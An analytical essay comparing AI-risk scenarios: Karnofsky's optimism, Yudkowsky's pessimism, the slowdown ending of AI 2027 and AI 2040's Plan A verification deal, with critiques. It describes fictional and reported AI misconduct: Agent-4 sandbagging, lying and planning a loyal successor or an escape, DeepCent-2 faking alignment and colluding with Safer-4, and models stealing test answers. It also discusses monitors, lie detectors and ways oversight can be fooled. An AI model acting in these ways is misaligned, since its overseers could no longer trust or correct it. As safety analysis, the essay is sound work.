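In the last part of Karnofsky's picture, aligned AIs greatly outnumber misaligned ones and use their numbers to keep it that way. A few misaligned systems might still do irreparable damage if attack is much easier than defence. Karnofsky thought the past gave little reason to expect this, because people who want to cause mass destruction do occasionally appear and have not done damage on that scale. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* is much gloomier about the same situation. It argues that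 even if takeoff is smooth and fairly pleasant, ordinary human beings and their interests will probably die out within a few decades unless the safeguards are perfect.

Karnofsky answered the main arguments for doom (a very fast takeoff, capable AI that is misaligned by nature, and an advantage for attackers) by saying each seemed less than 50 per cent likely to him. This is weaker than it sounds, because if each had a 40 per cent chance of being right and they were independent, the chance that at least one was right would be 78 per cent. But they probably aren't independent, and none of them makes catastrophe certain. Even a 22 per cent chance that all three are wrong would be enough for his claim, which was only that the odds of avoiding catastrophe are better than one in ten.

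Karnofsky granted that many people would find the story "vague, wishful and wildly unrealistic", and that they might be right. He also said it lacked a security mindset, the habit of asking how a system could fail when somebody is trying to break it. Almost every step in the essay is something that "could work", and he expected readers to think of ways it might not.

### Luck as the default

Karnofsky argued that "luck could be enough" should be the strong default, and that the burden of proof lies with people who think it could not. He reasoned that an AI takeover is a fairly specific event, and that assuming little safety work does not narrow down the future very much, so it would take a strong argument to show that takeover is certain. He added that most successful human ventures look like "dumpster fires" up close, and gave as examples the eradication of smallpox, the progress of solar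 power and the absence of any nuclear detonation outside tests since 1945.

The word "dignity" came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In "Death with Dignity", posted on April Fools' Day 2022 but serious in substance, he wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment or even try very hard. He thought people could still help humanity die with more dignity, which he measured by the logarithm of its odds of survival, so that doubling the odds earns one bit of dignity whatever they were before.

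The same improvement in the odds raises the probability of survival by different amounts depending on the starting point, because probability plotted against the logarithm of the odds follows an S-shaped "logistic success curve". Doubling the odds raises a 0.1 per cent chance to about 0.2 per cent, a 10 per cent chance to about 18 per cent, and a 50 per cent chance to about 67 per cent. Yudkowsky placed humanity at the flat bottom of the curve. Karnofsky placed it somewhere on the slope, where every improvement in research, monitoring or security might help. But middling odds alone do not mean that more effort will help much. The two forecasters also put Magma on the steep part of the curve, yet thought that doubling the effort would add about two percentage points at most.

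Yudkowsky gave reasons for his pessimism in "AGI Ruin" two months later. He said he would accept a powerful AI with less than an even chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thought even this was out of reach. Engineers normally learn from failures, but the first failure with a sufficiently dangerous AI kills everyone, so alignment has to work on the first critical try. Tests on weaker systems are a poor substitute, because some problems appear only once a system is powerful enough to be dangerous. Training a system to score well on a goal does not give it that goal. Natural selection, for example, "trained" people to have descendants, but they invented contraception. A capable model will also learn to exploit any predictable mistakes its human judges make. No company can solve the problem by stopping, since others will build the same thing soon afterwards.

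He also warned against planning around a convenient piece of luck, because someone who allows themselves one such assumption tends to allow a second and a third, and ends up planning for a world that does not exist. This warning applies to some of Karnofsky's steps more than others. The essay offers three ways through the second stage, any one of which would be enough, but all three require the first stage to have gone well, and the essay offers no alternative to that.

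The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether success with human-level AI carries over to stronger AI. In a discussion under *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post about a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, one participant thought it obvious that testing someone who cannot take over differs from testing someone who can, because only the second has a real incentive to betray you, but admitted to having little more than an intuition to support this. On the other side, a commenter on *The Problem* argued that even three years of work with near-human AI would make it much harder to say whether a takeover was likely. For this reason, I find Karnofsky persuasive against near-certain doom, though uncertainty about such a period does not make the outcome good.

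Other readers disputed the default. One agreed that pessimists bear the burden of proof but denied that the default was strong, arguing that people who introduce revolutionary technologies have almost never shown much foresight about the long-term effects. For example, social media companies made few efforts to prevent harm to society, and the food industry did little about obesity. The reader argued that humanity has never really been in control of technological progress, so a good outcome would require a radical improvement and not just the absence of a catastrophe.

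Karnofsky's smallpox example does not answer this well, since eradication was a deliberate campaign against a disease, not the management of a profitable new product. Solar subsidies are a closer case, but they encouraged a technology instead of restraining one. However, Karnofsky and the reader were partly discussing different things, since Karnofsky defended the chance of avoiding takeover and the reader wanted to know how humanity would get a good future. The world could muddle past misaligned AI and still handle the technology as badly as it handled social media.

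Some commenters thought there had already been some luck, because language models pick up detailed knowledge of human values from ordinary text, which many people had expected to be much harder. Another commenter replied that knowing what makes people happy is different from caring about it. The same text also contains plenty of ambition and competitiveness, and training has to determine which traits the model ends up with.

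### The 2023 premises in 2026

Karnofsky based part of his optimism on how companies trained models at the time. The most capable models had gone through a lot of pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and only a tiny amount of reinforcement learning, in which it tries things and receives rewards. Training on the results of long tasks was still unwieldy. He thought the shortest path from there to transformative AI looked relatively favourable, because the model would have many human concepts and few opportunities to benefit from deception.

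Pretraining on human writing is still the foundation, so the argument about human concepts still applies. Most of the additions he imagined now exist, including models that can work with images, keep very long texts in memory, and run copies of themselves on parts of a job.

The premise about reinforcement learning no longer holds. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. In January 2025 DeepSeek described a method that mainly rewards a model for reaching the right final answer. Companies now train agents on long tasks similarly, for instance by checking whether a finished program passes its tests. This is the outcome-based training that Karnofsky considered more dangerous. He had guessed that training would move this way, and thought that models without ambitious goals of their own might still result, but he could no longer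 call the current path favourable for the reason he gave in 2023.

Automatic tests are cheaper and more consistent than human judges, but a model may find a way to pass them without doing the work. OpenAI's models did something similar in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. This happened during an evaluation, so it does not prove that the models had learned to cheat in training, but it shows that today's systems can find such opportunities. Accurate rewards therefore require much better security around the tests than they did when models only wrote short answers.

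Karnofsky's essay assumed that safety work would hardly grow, and treated more growth as a bonus the world might have to do without. That assumption has proved too pessimistic. In an interview with the podcaster Wiblin, Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, said there was now a large amount of concrete, well-defined work to do in AI safety, and listed 39 projects he would like to see. His wife is Anthropic's president, and he had disclosed in 2023 that this might affect his views on AI companies.

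## The slowdown ending of AI 2027

Karnofsky left open how Magma would discover that its best system was misaligned, and what its rivals would do while it started again. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) answer both questions in a scenario with specific dates and two endings. They wrote the race ending first, without a particular outcome in mind, and it finishes with AI killing nearly everyone in 2030. Then they went back to October 2027 and wrote the slowdown ending specifically to show how people might stay in control.

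### The story up to the vote

In February 2027 China steals OpenBrain's Agent-2 weights (the file that makes up the trained model), which helps the Chinese company DeepCent stay close behind. By September OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about fifty times human thinking speed.

Agent-4 is misaligned because its training mostly rewarded success at hard tasks. Training could distinguish honest answers from honest-looking ones only where the answers could be checked. Agent-4 plans to build a successor that serves Agent-4. Two signs suggest that it is misaligned, though either could be a false alarm. When an older model adds random noise to Agent-4, it gets better at some alignment tasks, as if it had been doing them badly on purpose. Probes of its internal activity also keep detecting thoughts about deception and takeover. A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the New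 York Times. After a public outcry, the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders to decide what to do.

### Catching Agent-4

The committee votes 6–4 to slow down in this ending and 6–4 to continue in the race ending. AI 2027 attributes the slowdown to public pressure and the members' own fears, but the race ending has the same outcry, the same evidence and the same rival two months behind. Nothing in the story explains why two members vote differently, so AI 2027 assumes this step. That is reasonable if the aim is to compare two decisions, but anyone who hopes for this ending needs the committee to vote for the slowdown.

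OpenBrain then cuts the shared memory through which Agent-4's copies communicate, and adds several dozen outside researchers to the roughly ten people it had with experience of the problem. The team isolates saved versions of Agent-4 from different weeks and asks each the same detailed questions about its research. Because the versions can't agree on a story, they tell contradictory lies. With the help of a new lie detector, the researchers work out that Agent-4 has learned a great deal about how models work internally and has been hiding it. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down.

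AI 2027 makes a decent case for the interrogation, because separated liars do find it hard to stay consistent. It assumes that Agent-4's discoveries are still simple enough for people to understand, and that Agent-4 does not resist.

### Models that think in English

Agent-4 does much of its thinking in "neuralese", long lists of numbers that people cannot read. OpenBrain goes back to models that have to reason in English, and it avoids training the written reasoning to look nice, since that could teach a model to hide its plans. The first of these models, Safer-1, makes AI research 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but researchers would notice any serious plotting. According to a footnote, OpenBrain builds Safer-1 with Agent-4's help because people can no longer do such work quickly enough alone, and the company thinks it can keep Agent-4 under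 control.

Researchers try many training methods and read each resulting model's reasoning to see which goals it has learned. By January 2028 they have Safer-2, which is aligned, readable and about as capable as Agent-4 was in October. People can't read the thoughts of the more advanced Safer-3, but Safer-2 can. Safer-3 designs Safer-4, a superintelligence, by April.

An appendix sets out this procedure and some methods the researchers might try, such as keeping the model unaware of its situation during parts of training, or using 40 per cent of the compute budget for alignment training instead of 1 per cent. AI 2027 argues for the procedure but stipulates that it succeeds, and within a couple of months. Trying many methods also creates a risk of choosing a misaligned model that looks aligned. Suppose one method in a hundred produces an aligned model, and two in a hundred produce a misaligned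 model whose reasoning looks innocent. A team that stops at the first model that looks good will be wrong two times out of three. OpenBrain's precautions, such as automatically rewording the model's thoughts to destroy hidden messages, should make innocent-looking misaligned models rarer, but nobody knows by how much.

The researchers have a way to find out that training has failed with Safer-2, and they use it repeatedly, but they have no such way with Safer-4. AIs wrote most of Safer-4's tests and most of the argument that it is safe, and AI 2027 acknowledges that if Safer-4 is misaligned, the team will find out too late. Some of the researchers beg for more time and don't get it. The race ending reaches superintelligence in December 2027, so the slowdown delays it by only about four months.

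### Merging the American companies

OpenBrain loses its lead by starting again. In November 2027 the President uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the government power over industry for national defence, to shut down the projects of the next five American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20 to 50 per cent, and DeepCent has about 10 per cent.

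The other companies' leaders agree to the merger because they get a share of power in the merged project and do not trust OpenBrain to run it alone. The story needs an incentive like this to be plausible. But a footnote adds that the merger is legally and politically possible only because they file no lawsuits and accept token payments for their chips. AI 2027 therefore assumes extremely smooth negotiations. All five have to cooperate within weeks, and a single holdout might cause a delay longer than the two months OpenBrain had to spare.

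### The deal with China's AI

In December 2027 diplomats consider a pause, a joint project and an international inspection body. The two countries have been developing ways to verify a deal, such as tamper-resistant devices that report what a chip is doing. But neither government fully trusts the devices or wants to look weak, so nothing happens. China is afraid of falling behind and orders DeepCent to use an alignment method that seems promising to everyone present. The method fails, and the next model, DeepCent-2, only pretends to be aligned.

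In July 2028, DeepCent-2 secretly tells Safer-4 that it doesn't care about China and offers to betray it. The two AIs divide up the resources of space, with most going to Safer-4 and its American partners, and draft a peace treaty for the public. A new AI called Consensus-1 will enforce the treaty, and both countries will gradually replace their chips with ones that can run only Consensus-1.

AI 2027 argues that this mechanism could work because if people can align a superintelligence to a company's rules, they can align one to a treaty. It adds that if a country cheats when 30 per cent of its chips are already running the treaty's AI, it has to fight part of its own infrastructure. The deal also depends on luck, since China considers going to war over its growing disadvantage but does not. Above all, it depends on Safer-4 being aligned and reporting the secret talks truthfully to the White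 House. The race ending has a very similar treaty in 2029, also enforced by an AI called Consensus-1, but there both negotiating AIs are misaligned and Consensus-1 wipes out humanity the following year. In both endings, the leaders who sign have no reliable way to tell whether the AIs that negotiated their treaty are aligned.

### Who holds power at the end

The merger leaves control of the AIs with a committee of ten to twenty people, half of them technology executives and half government officials, including the President. A few fantasise about taking over the world, but none tries, because some have scruples, others fear betrayal, and secret loyalties are hard to hide in a model whose thoughts people can read. Members can also read one another's conversations with the AIs. Before the 2028 election, the committee gives both parties equal access to AI help, partly out of idealism and partly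 because somebody might blow the whistle if it didn't.

These are real arguments, but they depend on the character of a few people. By about 2030 the AIs have organised a bloodless coup in China, and countries are joining a world government under obvious American control. The authors think the committee could plausibly either hand its power to Congress and then the public eventually, or keep it indefinitely. The story ends before anyone outside the committee can tell which has happened.

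### MIRI's "miracles"

In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, published in April 2025, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute praised the scenario and agreed with most of it, but called the race ending "the only realistic path presented". The slowdown ending, the researcher wrote, contained "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". The response speaks for its author and not for the whole institute. It grants that the slowdown was not meant to be realistic, and that exercises in hope are good if writers label them clearly. It has no numbered list of miracles, but it raises these doubts:

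- Agent-4 makes no preparations against a shutdown. An AI that had read *AI 2027* would see the risk and escape from its data centre as a precaution.
- National leaders take misalignment seriously. The researcher expected them to ask for better oversight, as they would with human staff, and not for a different kind of mind. This was not a firm objection.
- Researchers select hard for models that seem safe. This can teach models to pass the checks, and the researcher called it an instance of "The Most Forbidden Technique".
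- OpenBrain returns to a weaker model and no rival overtakes it. If both countries paused instead, enthusiasts would take models elsewhere, and both governments would probably cheat.
- Partisan politics hardly disturbs the American election.
- The political order survives international tension, fear of oligarchy and claims that owning AIs is slavery.

The first doubt holds up well. AI 2027 says Agent-4 behaves well because OpenBrain will trust it with more and more work as long as it seems aligned. That reason disappears when the newspaper prints the memo. The committee then debates whether to stop using Agent-4 while it is still handling the company's cybersecurity, and a note to the race ending says that it could more than likely break into the servers it runs on. One possible reply is that only the collective minds being shut down, not single copies, and that OpenBrain cuts the links between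 copies. But OpenBrain cuts them after the vote, which gives the collective time to prepare. AI Futures Project has since largely accepted the point. Its later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, is built partly on the idea that Agent-4 might plausibly not "go down without a fight".

The doubt about being overtaken depends more on the starting position. OpenBrain can risk going back because it begins two months ahead, acquires five times DeepCent's compute and uses cyberattacks to slow DeepCent by about 25 per cent, later 40. Even so, it has lost its lead by December and regains one only in February. MIRI's researcher expected several American companies to be close together and would not have been surprised if China had drawn level by August 2027. If DeepCent had been level, a two-month delay would have left OpenBrain far behind, because at its tenfold August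 research speed DeepCent makes twenty months' worth of ordinary algorithmic progress in that time. The step is therefore believable for a company with a clear lead and a government willing to give it other companies' chips, but not for a company in a close race. The worry about enthusiasts moving abroad matters less here because this ending contains no mutual pause.

### When readers take the ending as advice

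*AI 2027* describes itself in its introduction as "not a recommendation or exhortation", and says of the slowdown ending, "It does not represent a plan we actually think we should aim for." A note at the end adds that the slowdown "makes optimistic technical alignment assumptions" and is its authors' best guess at how people could muddle through with luck, hard work and "virtuous people winning power struggles". They wrote the race ending as the most plausible continuation, and the slowdown as the most likely way for humans to remain in control instead.

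They published it partly to draw out people who are more optimistic. They think Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be aiming for something like the slowdown, and they asked the companies to describe their own version, even if only in ten pages. They add in a footnote that most people they had talked to at the leading companies did not expect to have to slow down at all.

The objection is that readers will treat a published happy ending as endorsed, whatever the disclaimers say. A story with one terrible ending and one good one looks like a choice between them. One forum reader, listing what ordinary people could do if they accepted the scenario, suggested publicising it so that politicians would push for the slowdown, and moving to the United States because Americans would benefit most. Someone who used the ending as a model would wait until a misaligned AI was running the company, merge the industry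 under one small committee, and then try to beat China. These steps are ways out of a bad position in October 2027, and a planner with more time would try to avoid that position.

Experience with another caveat supports the objection. The authors warned in the first footnote that they did not expect events to move quite so fast. In the comments on *Thoughts on AI 2027*, one of them argued that this was prominent enough because general readers have different norms about caveats. But in November 2025 they added a note to the introduction "to prevent misunderstandings" about the date. Some readers do see the slowdown's darker side. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an introduction to a 2026 podcast interview with Kokotajlo, describes the scenario's two outcomes as extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

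### Later dates and a different plan

According to the November note, 2027 was the authors' most likely year for AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people across the board, but their median estimates were somewhat later. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had moved his dates back. According to figures discussed on the blog Second Thoughts, by May 2026 AI companies' revenue had reached 80 per cent of what the scenario predicted for that point, but AI's boost to research had reached only 17 per cent. Kokotajlo also thinks the intelligence explosion has partly begun, so his later dates do not mean he considers the danger remote.

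The team's July 2026 recommendation changes nearly every step on which the slowdown ending depends. In the new plan, governments make the deal themselves, before superintelligence exists, and can verify it. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Thomas Larsen, a co-author, as wanting development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". The plan spreads power widely and has several companies in several countries advance slowly, whereas the slowdown ending has one merged American project. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, a date based on how long the team wants governments to delay it rather than on a forecast of technical progress.

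## AI 2040: Plan A, step by step

*AI 2040* starts in a world on much the same course as *AI 2027*. Superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened, but this time governments act before any company has Agent-4. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as essentially an arms control deal. The United States and China jointly regulate the most advanced AI, so neither has to worry about the other cutting corners to get ahead. The AI Futures Project credits *AI 2040* to Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. More than a dozen supplements cover subjects such as verification, hidden projects and economics.

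### Who has to behave believably

AI 2040: Plan A stipulates that American leaders make only good choices, while everyone else follows their incentives and tries to thwart America when that benefits them. It therefore has to explain why China would sign a deal, but not why an American president would propose one. Its estimates also have to assume that China would cheat as much as it could.

How the rule applies to American AI companies is less clear. The authors expect the leading companies to oppose Plan A strongly. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, a reply to a policy specialist at Google DeepMind, adds that the plan would cut those companies' profits dramatically. A writer who asked whether the world was in equilibrium would normally have them use lawyers and lobbyists to fight the plan. But *A short summary of AI 2040* points out that the authors don't explore this opposition further,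 because they assume that the United States acts in everyone's best interests.

Many readers had trouble telling the team's hopes from its predictions. The team wishes it had made the distinction clearer, and says it wrote a supplement, *Plan A Assumptions*, partly to do so. Under the construction rule, the American government's actions are hopes. China's reactions, the number of chips China could hide, and the speed of economic growth are meant as predictions that assume those actions.

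### The choice in 2029

In the late 2020s there are several "Mythos moments", shocks like the official alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026. The American government realises that it has no control over AI while the race lasts. But its analysts keep warning that if America slows down alone, China will pull ahead. According to the AI commentator Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the authors expect the 2028 presidential election to be all about AI, and one of the candidates' bold proposals to become policy in 2029. The scenario sketches five options:

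- Plan A, "Coordinated Slowdown": America makes a deal with China to slow down.
- Plan B, "Fight China": America sabotages rival projects to gain time.
- Plan C, "Burn the Lead": America spends its lead over China on safety, roughly as in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.
- Plan D, "Race to ASI": companies carry on towards superintelligence at full speed, which Zvi thinks is still mostly what is happening.
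- Plan S, "Shut It All Down": governments stop the development of more capable AI altogether.

AI 2040 is sympathetic to Plan S. It says Plan S is the better plan if a deal would be stable and if more capable AIs would do little to help with safety, or would add more risk than they removed. Plan A is better if the deal is likely to break down and more capable AIs would be both safe and useful in the meantime. AI 2040 says even a well-run shutdown would plausibly collapse within about a decade into another dangerous race. The best versions of Plan S, it says, are those whose supporters admit this and treat the shutdown as a few years in which to plan a safe way forward, and these versions are not very different from Plan A.

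### The deal with China

The president proposes joint regulation, and China agrees. Astral Codex Ten reports that this is one of the steps the team worked hardest to justify. China shares America's worries about the speed of change and losing control of AI. In the scenario's 2029, it is also well behind America in both AI capabilities and compute, so an enforced tie would improve its position. This argument gets weaker as China catches up, so *A short summary of AI 2040* predicts that a treaty would be harder to reach if America loses its lead.

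Both countries declare where their AI chips are, and the whole world temporarily stops training new models. Companies could probably keep serving customers with existing models, while inspectors check that the chips are used for nothing else. After long negotiations, training resumes under joint rules. Each country regulates its own companies, with no global regulator, and everyone can check what the others are doing. Other countries join as observers with little say. In return, they get access to the AIs, data centres on their territory and a share of the new wealth.

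Kokotajlo expects the agreement to keep hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact, rather than being a treaty that two leaders simply sign. By late July 2026, a few weeks after the scenario came out, he also thought America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He thinks Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too.

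### The technology that did not exist

Neither country trusts the other, so the deal depends on verification. The AI Futures Project found that its draft had a gap here, and added a crash programme to develop the missing technology. The programme is called "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", which recalls the American effort to produce COVID-19 vaccines.

The programme has to produce equipment that lets each country see what the other's data centres are doing without exposing everything in them. According to Astral Codex Ten, the equipment would take one or two years to prepare. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* estimates that the initial hardware would cost under $10 billion and that the equipment would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre.

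Friedman is much less confident. He points out that the project's own assessment lists core work, such as physical inspection and large-scale monitoring, as not started or not on track. Yet the scenario goes from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. Both accounts could be accurate, because a technology can need only two years of intense work while hardly anyone is working on it. The authors accept that if the research takes longer, the deal will be riskier, more expensive and more frantic, though they would still prefer it to the other plans.

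For inspections to begin in 2029, a programme lasting one to two years has to start in 2027 or 2028, before the new president takes office. The repair makes the story more consistent, but it requires foresight from America earlier than the rest of the plan does. This is a modest assumption, because the programme would cost little compared with what companies spend on data centres, and America could start it without anybody's consent.

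### Counting the chips

Once inspectors can do their job, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move almost all of them to licensed data centres that the other side can audit. New chips are easier to control because only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, can design them, and only a few factories can make them. Most existing chips are in data centres the size of small cities, and inspectors can trace many of the others through sales records.

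Astral Codex Ten reports the team's estimate that governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The figure of about 99 per cent in the interview with Kokotajlo measures something slightly different, the share of AI compute in data centres large enough to declare.

In a passage quoted under *Additional research for Plan A*, its list of open questions, the team supposes that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal and that both governments are competent. The team is 80 per cent confident that China could then acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without America getting unambiguous evidence. Assuming that 1.5 per cent is missing is therefore pessimistic.

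But these percentages are shares of the world's chips. If China owned a tenth of the world's chips, 1.4 per cent of the world total would be 14 per cent of China's stock. So the percentages don't support Astral Codex Ten's claim that American inspectors would see at least 98.5 per cent of the chips in China.

The danger depends mostly on what a hidden project could do with its chips. Before allowing for the chance of discovery, the team's median estimate is that it would have the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. The team calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. A reply on the team's behalf under Zvi's post gives a chance of around 10 per cent that it would reach the level of top human experts undetected before 2040. The project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before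 the deal. It would also struggle to use the legal AIs for its research, because monitors would be watching how people used them.

All of this assumes the deal comes in time. In the scenario, it starts a year before AI can fully automate coding. The discussion under *Additional research for Plan A* includes a warning that hidden projects would be much more worrying if the deal started once AI could already do this, because they would begin with far better AI. A government that waited for one more alarming incident could lose much of that one-year margin.

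### Research in the open

In the early 2030s, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek train more capable models in the monitored data centres. Capabilities have a ceiling, which both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount.

The companies also have to publish their research, including model architectures, training methods and alignment techniques. "AI 2040: Plan A" calls this Total Research Transparency. Customers' conversations stay private. Kokotajlo argues that openness would improve safety research and make it easier for outsiders to notice dangerous practices. People could also see exactly which values a company was putting into its AIs. Without secret methods, other companies and countries would catch up, which would prevent a few chief executives or one president from controlling all the most capable systems. Regulators would ban only the most obviously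 dangerous kinds of research, and the public could inspect the evidence for each ban.

Companies would not publish model weights, however. Anyone with the weights of a highly capable model could remove its safeguards and use it to design a biological weapon. A hidden project could also use it to start an intelligence explosion. In the scenario's default course, without a deal, AI goes from the level of top experts to superintelligence in only two months.

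The plan heavily restricts progress in algorithms but lets the legal companies' compute grow, because a hidden project can copy a training method from a published paper but not a data centre.

### Making progress reversible

If the deal broke down after several years of building all that compute, the race would resume with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much, and would go even faster than before. Kokotajlo wants a breakdown to put the world back roughly where it was before the deal, which means destroying the data centres built since.

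One method is a kill switch that the rival controls. Another is to build data centres in third countries where the owner could not easily defend them. In the scenario, China puts its new data centres in Canada, and America puts its own in Mongolia. The hosts receive money, jobs and a share in the AI economy. If the deal ends, America and Canada move to seize the Chinese data centres, and China destroys its chips to keep them from America. The same happens in Mongolia with the roles reversed. "AI 2040: Plan A" calls this "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". These locations were chosen so that neither power has to attack the other's homeland, which could start a world war.

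In *Plan A Assumptions*, Larsen considers the new data centres a good idea only if growing quickly has large benefits, for example because hidden projects are a serious threat. Verification must also be reliable, as must the destruction of the data centres if the deal fails. These conditions are demanding because the last cannot be fully tested until the deal has broken down.

Even if the chips were destroyed, people would still know what companies had published over years of research. Kokotajlo says that "maybe not all" of the progress would be reversible. The limits on algorithms also matter here, because the less companies have learned about making AI more capable, the closer a breakdown would bring the world to where it was before.

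### The pause and the boom

Plan A does not give the world unlimited time, partly because treaties end and hidden projects advance. Chips and algorithms also improve, so a model that needs an enormous data centre today might one day need only a university's computers, and nobody could then verify a deal. The two countries therefore move as fast as they think is safe until the mid-2030s, then pause at what the plan calls "top-expert-dominating AI", which matches the best human experts but is cheaper and faster.

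Safety in this period depends on keeping the AIs in secured data centres, where people and other AIs monitor them. The authors do not expect these measures to contain a superintelligence, so they place the pause at this level. Meanwhile, enormous numbers of AIs work on alignment.

If alignment is still unsolved, the rules allow the pause to continue indefinitely. But a pause that lasted into the 2040s would become more dangerous in some ways, because hidden projects would keep running and each new government would have to decide whether to stay in the deal.

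In the scenario, the economy grows faster during the slowdown than it ever has before. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. GDP growth reaches about 85 per cent a year by 2032–33. Countries worry that unequal growth could start another arms race, so they agree to limit growth to one doubling a year by capping compute and trading permits for it. If America grew by 150 per cent a year and China by 100, the ratio of America's economy to China's would rise ninefold in ten years. Governments also confine the fastest AI-driven growth to special economic zones, where all parties can watch for dangerous uses such as new biological weapons. According to a footnote quoted by a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog, world GDP grows roughly 200-fold in the 2030s, or between seven and eight doublings.

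By 2036–37, only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work. Everyone receives a "citizen's dividend", which starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035. That is a 64-fold increase in two years, whereas an economy that doubles every year would grow only fourfold in that time. The dividend rises faster because the government ties it to compute production, and the dollar amounts are adjusted for a dramatic fall in the prices of most other things. People feel very rich, but Kokotajlo expects old political factions and ideologies to fall apart, and he does not claim to know what would replace them.

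Astral Codex Ten calls this part of the story a "pleasant fantasy". Even with wise leaders, voters have to accept enormous changes. The authors hope that trustworthy AI forecasters would advise voters and politicians and convince them which policies will work. They also propose a heavy tax on AI persuasion, though they admit they don't love this solution. These forecasters make the construction rule less restrictive than it looks, because they extend to the American public the good judgement that the story assumes in its leaders.

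Larsen acknowledges that mainstream economists expect growth of about 3 per cent a year to continue. Zvi thinks the plan would survive much smaller economic effects. That seems right for the chip inspections and open research, which do not need a boom, but less clear for the parts that depend on having plenty to share, such as the dividend and the payments that persuade other countries to join.

### The handover

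Around 2040, when people are very certain that the AIs are fully aligned, they give the AIs what Astral Codex Ten calls the "sovereignty layer" of government and keep the "policy layer" themselves. An American president or a Chinese leader still makes the day-to-day decisions, but an aligned AI controls the missiles and refuses if one of them attempts a coup or orders a nuclear attack for no reason. AI 2040: Plan A justifies this on the grounds that the main dangers left by then, such as war or a broken deal, come from people.

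In the story, the AIs start an intelligence explosion soon afterwards. Astral Codex Ten says that this timing is only "for narrative flow", and that if the AIs asked to wait until 2100 to make sure superintelligence was safe, people should agree. Waiting would be much less risky by then, because aligned AIs would already be guarding against war and cheating.

The good ending depends on the handover more than on any other step, and the alignment research behind it could fail even under wise leaders. The authors worry most that a harmful AI design will get past every safeguard, and they describe at length how this could happen. They also consider what happens if regulators approve a flawed safety case (the argument and evidence that a system is safe). Unlike in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, people have years rather than months to find such a mistake, and researchers outside the companies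 can look for it too.

### The authors' odds

Friedman reports that individual authors give Plan A a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening. The range in the interview with Kokotajlo is 5 to 20 per cent, which should be higher because it covers Plan A "or something like it". Greenblatt, in a comment that Zvi quotes, agrees that the plan "isn't likely to happen". He thinks an incomplete or badly executed version would still help, because verification and strong transparency would achieve a lot even without the rest.

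Even if governments make the deal, it may not last. Friedman cites the team's estimate of a roughly 48 per cent chance that it collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years, and the reply under Zvi's post gives a similar figure, about 50 per cent by 2040. So Plan A is not obviously much more durable than the shutdown that AI 2040 rejects as unstable. Preferring Plan A makes sense mainly if the AIs of the early 2030s can do a lot of useful safety work before the deal breaks down.

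Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if the world follows Plan A, which the interview summary compares to "playing Russian roulette with everyone". He considers the alternatives worse, and thinks people would more likely than not lose control of AI in a race. The 15 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with the 48 per cent chance of breakdown. If every breakdown led back to such a race, that alone would put the risk of losing control at about 24 per cent or more.

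Kokotajlo's 15 per cent may cover only worlds in which the deal holds. If so, and if a breakdown carries a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe, the overall risk of signing would be about 32 per cent. Alternatively, he may expect most failures to be much milder than today's race, either because an impaired deal would still restrain people somewhat or because the world would restart the race with fewer chips and years of published safety research. His 15 per cent could then cover the whole plan, but only if the measures for reversing progress worked.

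## What critics found in Plan A

The AI Futures Project asked critics to compare Plan A with the best existing plans rather than "some hazy but pleasant fantasy" in which nobody has to make hard choices. Several people responded in July 2026. Some disagreed fundamentally, such as Séb Krier, who rejects this kind of planning, and Nate Soares, who liked the scenario but expects people working with AIs on alignment to reach wrong answers. Others accepted most of the premises and checked whether the steps would work.

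### Ten thousand times the compute

Tom Davidson, whose takeoff model Karnofsky relied on, thinks the plan could make an intelligence explosion more dangerous if the deal fails. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026) compares the plan to a city that stops a fire outside its gates, then builds huge wooden structures to study it. The wood stands for the compute that companies keep adding after 2030 while the deal holds software back.

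In one of the plan's supplements, the world's compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033. That multiplies it by about 125, which Davidson rounds to 100. Over the next seven years, one at the same rate and six slower, it grows by a factor of roughly 80, or 100 in round numbers. By 2040 there is about 10,000 times as much compute as in 2030.

The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. With a hundred times as much compute in 2033 as in 2030, an explosion would be about 25 times faster (5 × 5). With ten thousand times as much in 2040, it would be about 625 times faster (5 × 5 × 5 × 5). An explosion that would have lasted a year in 2030 would last about two weeks in 2033 and about fourteen hours in 2040.

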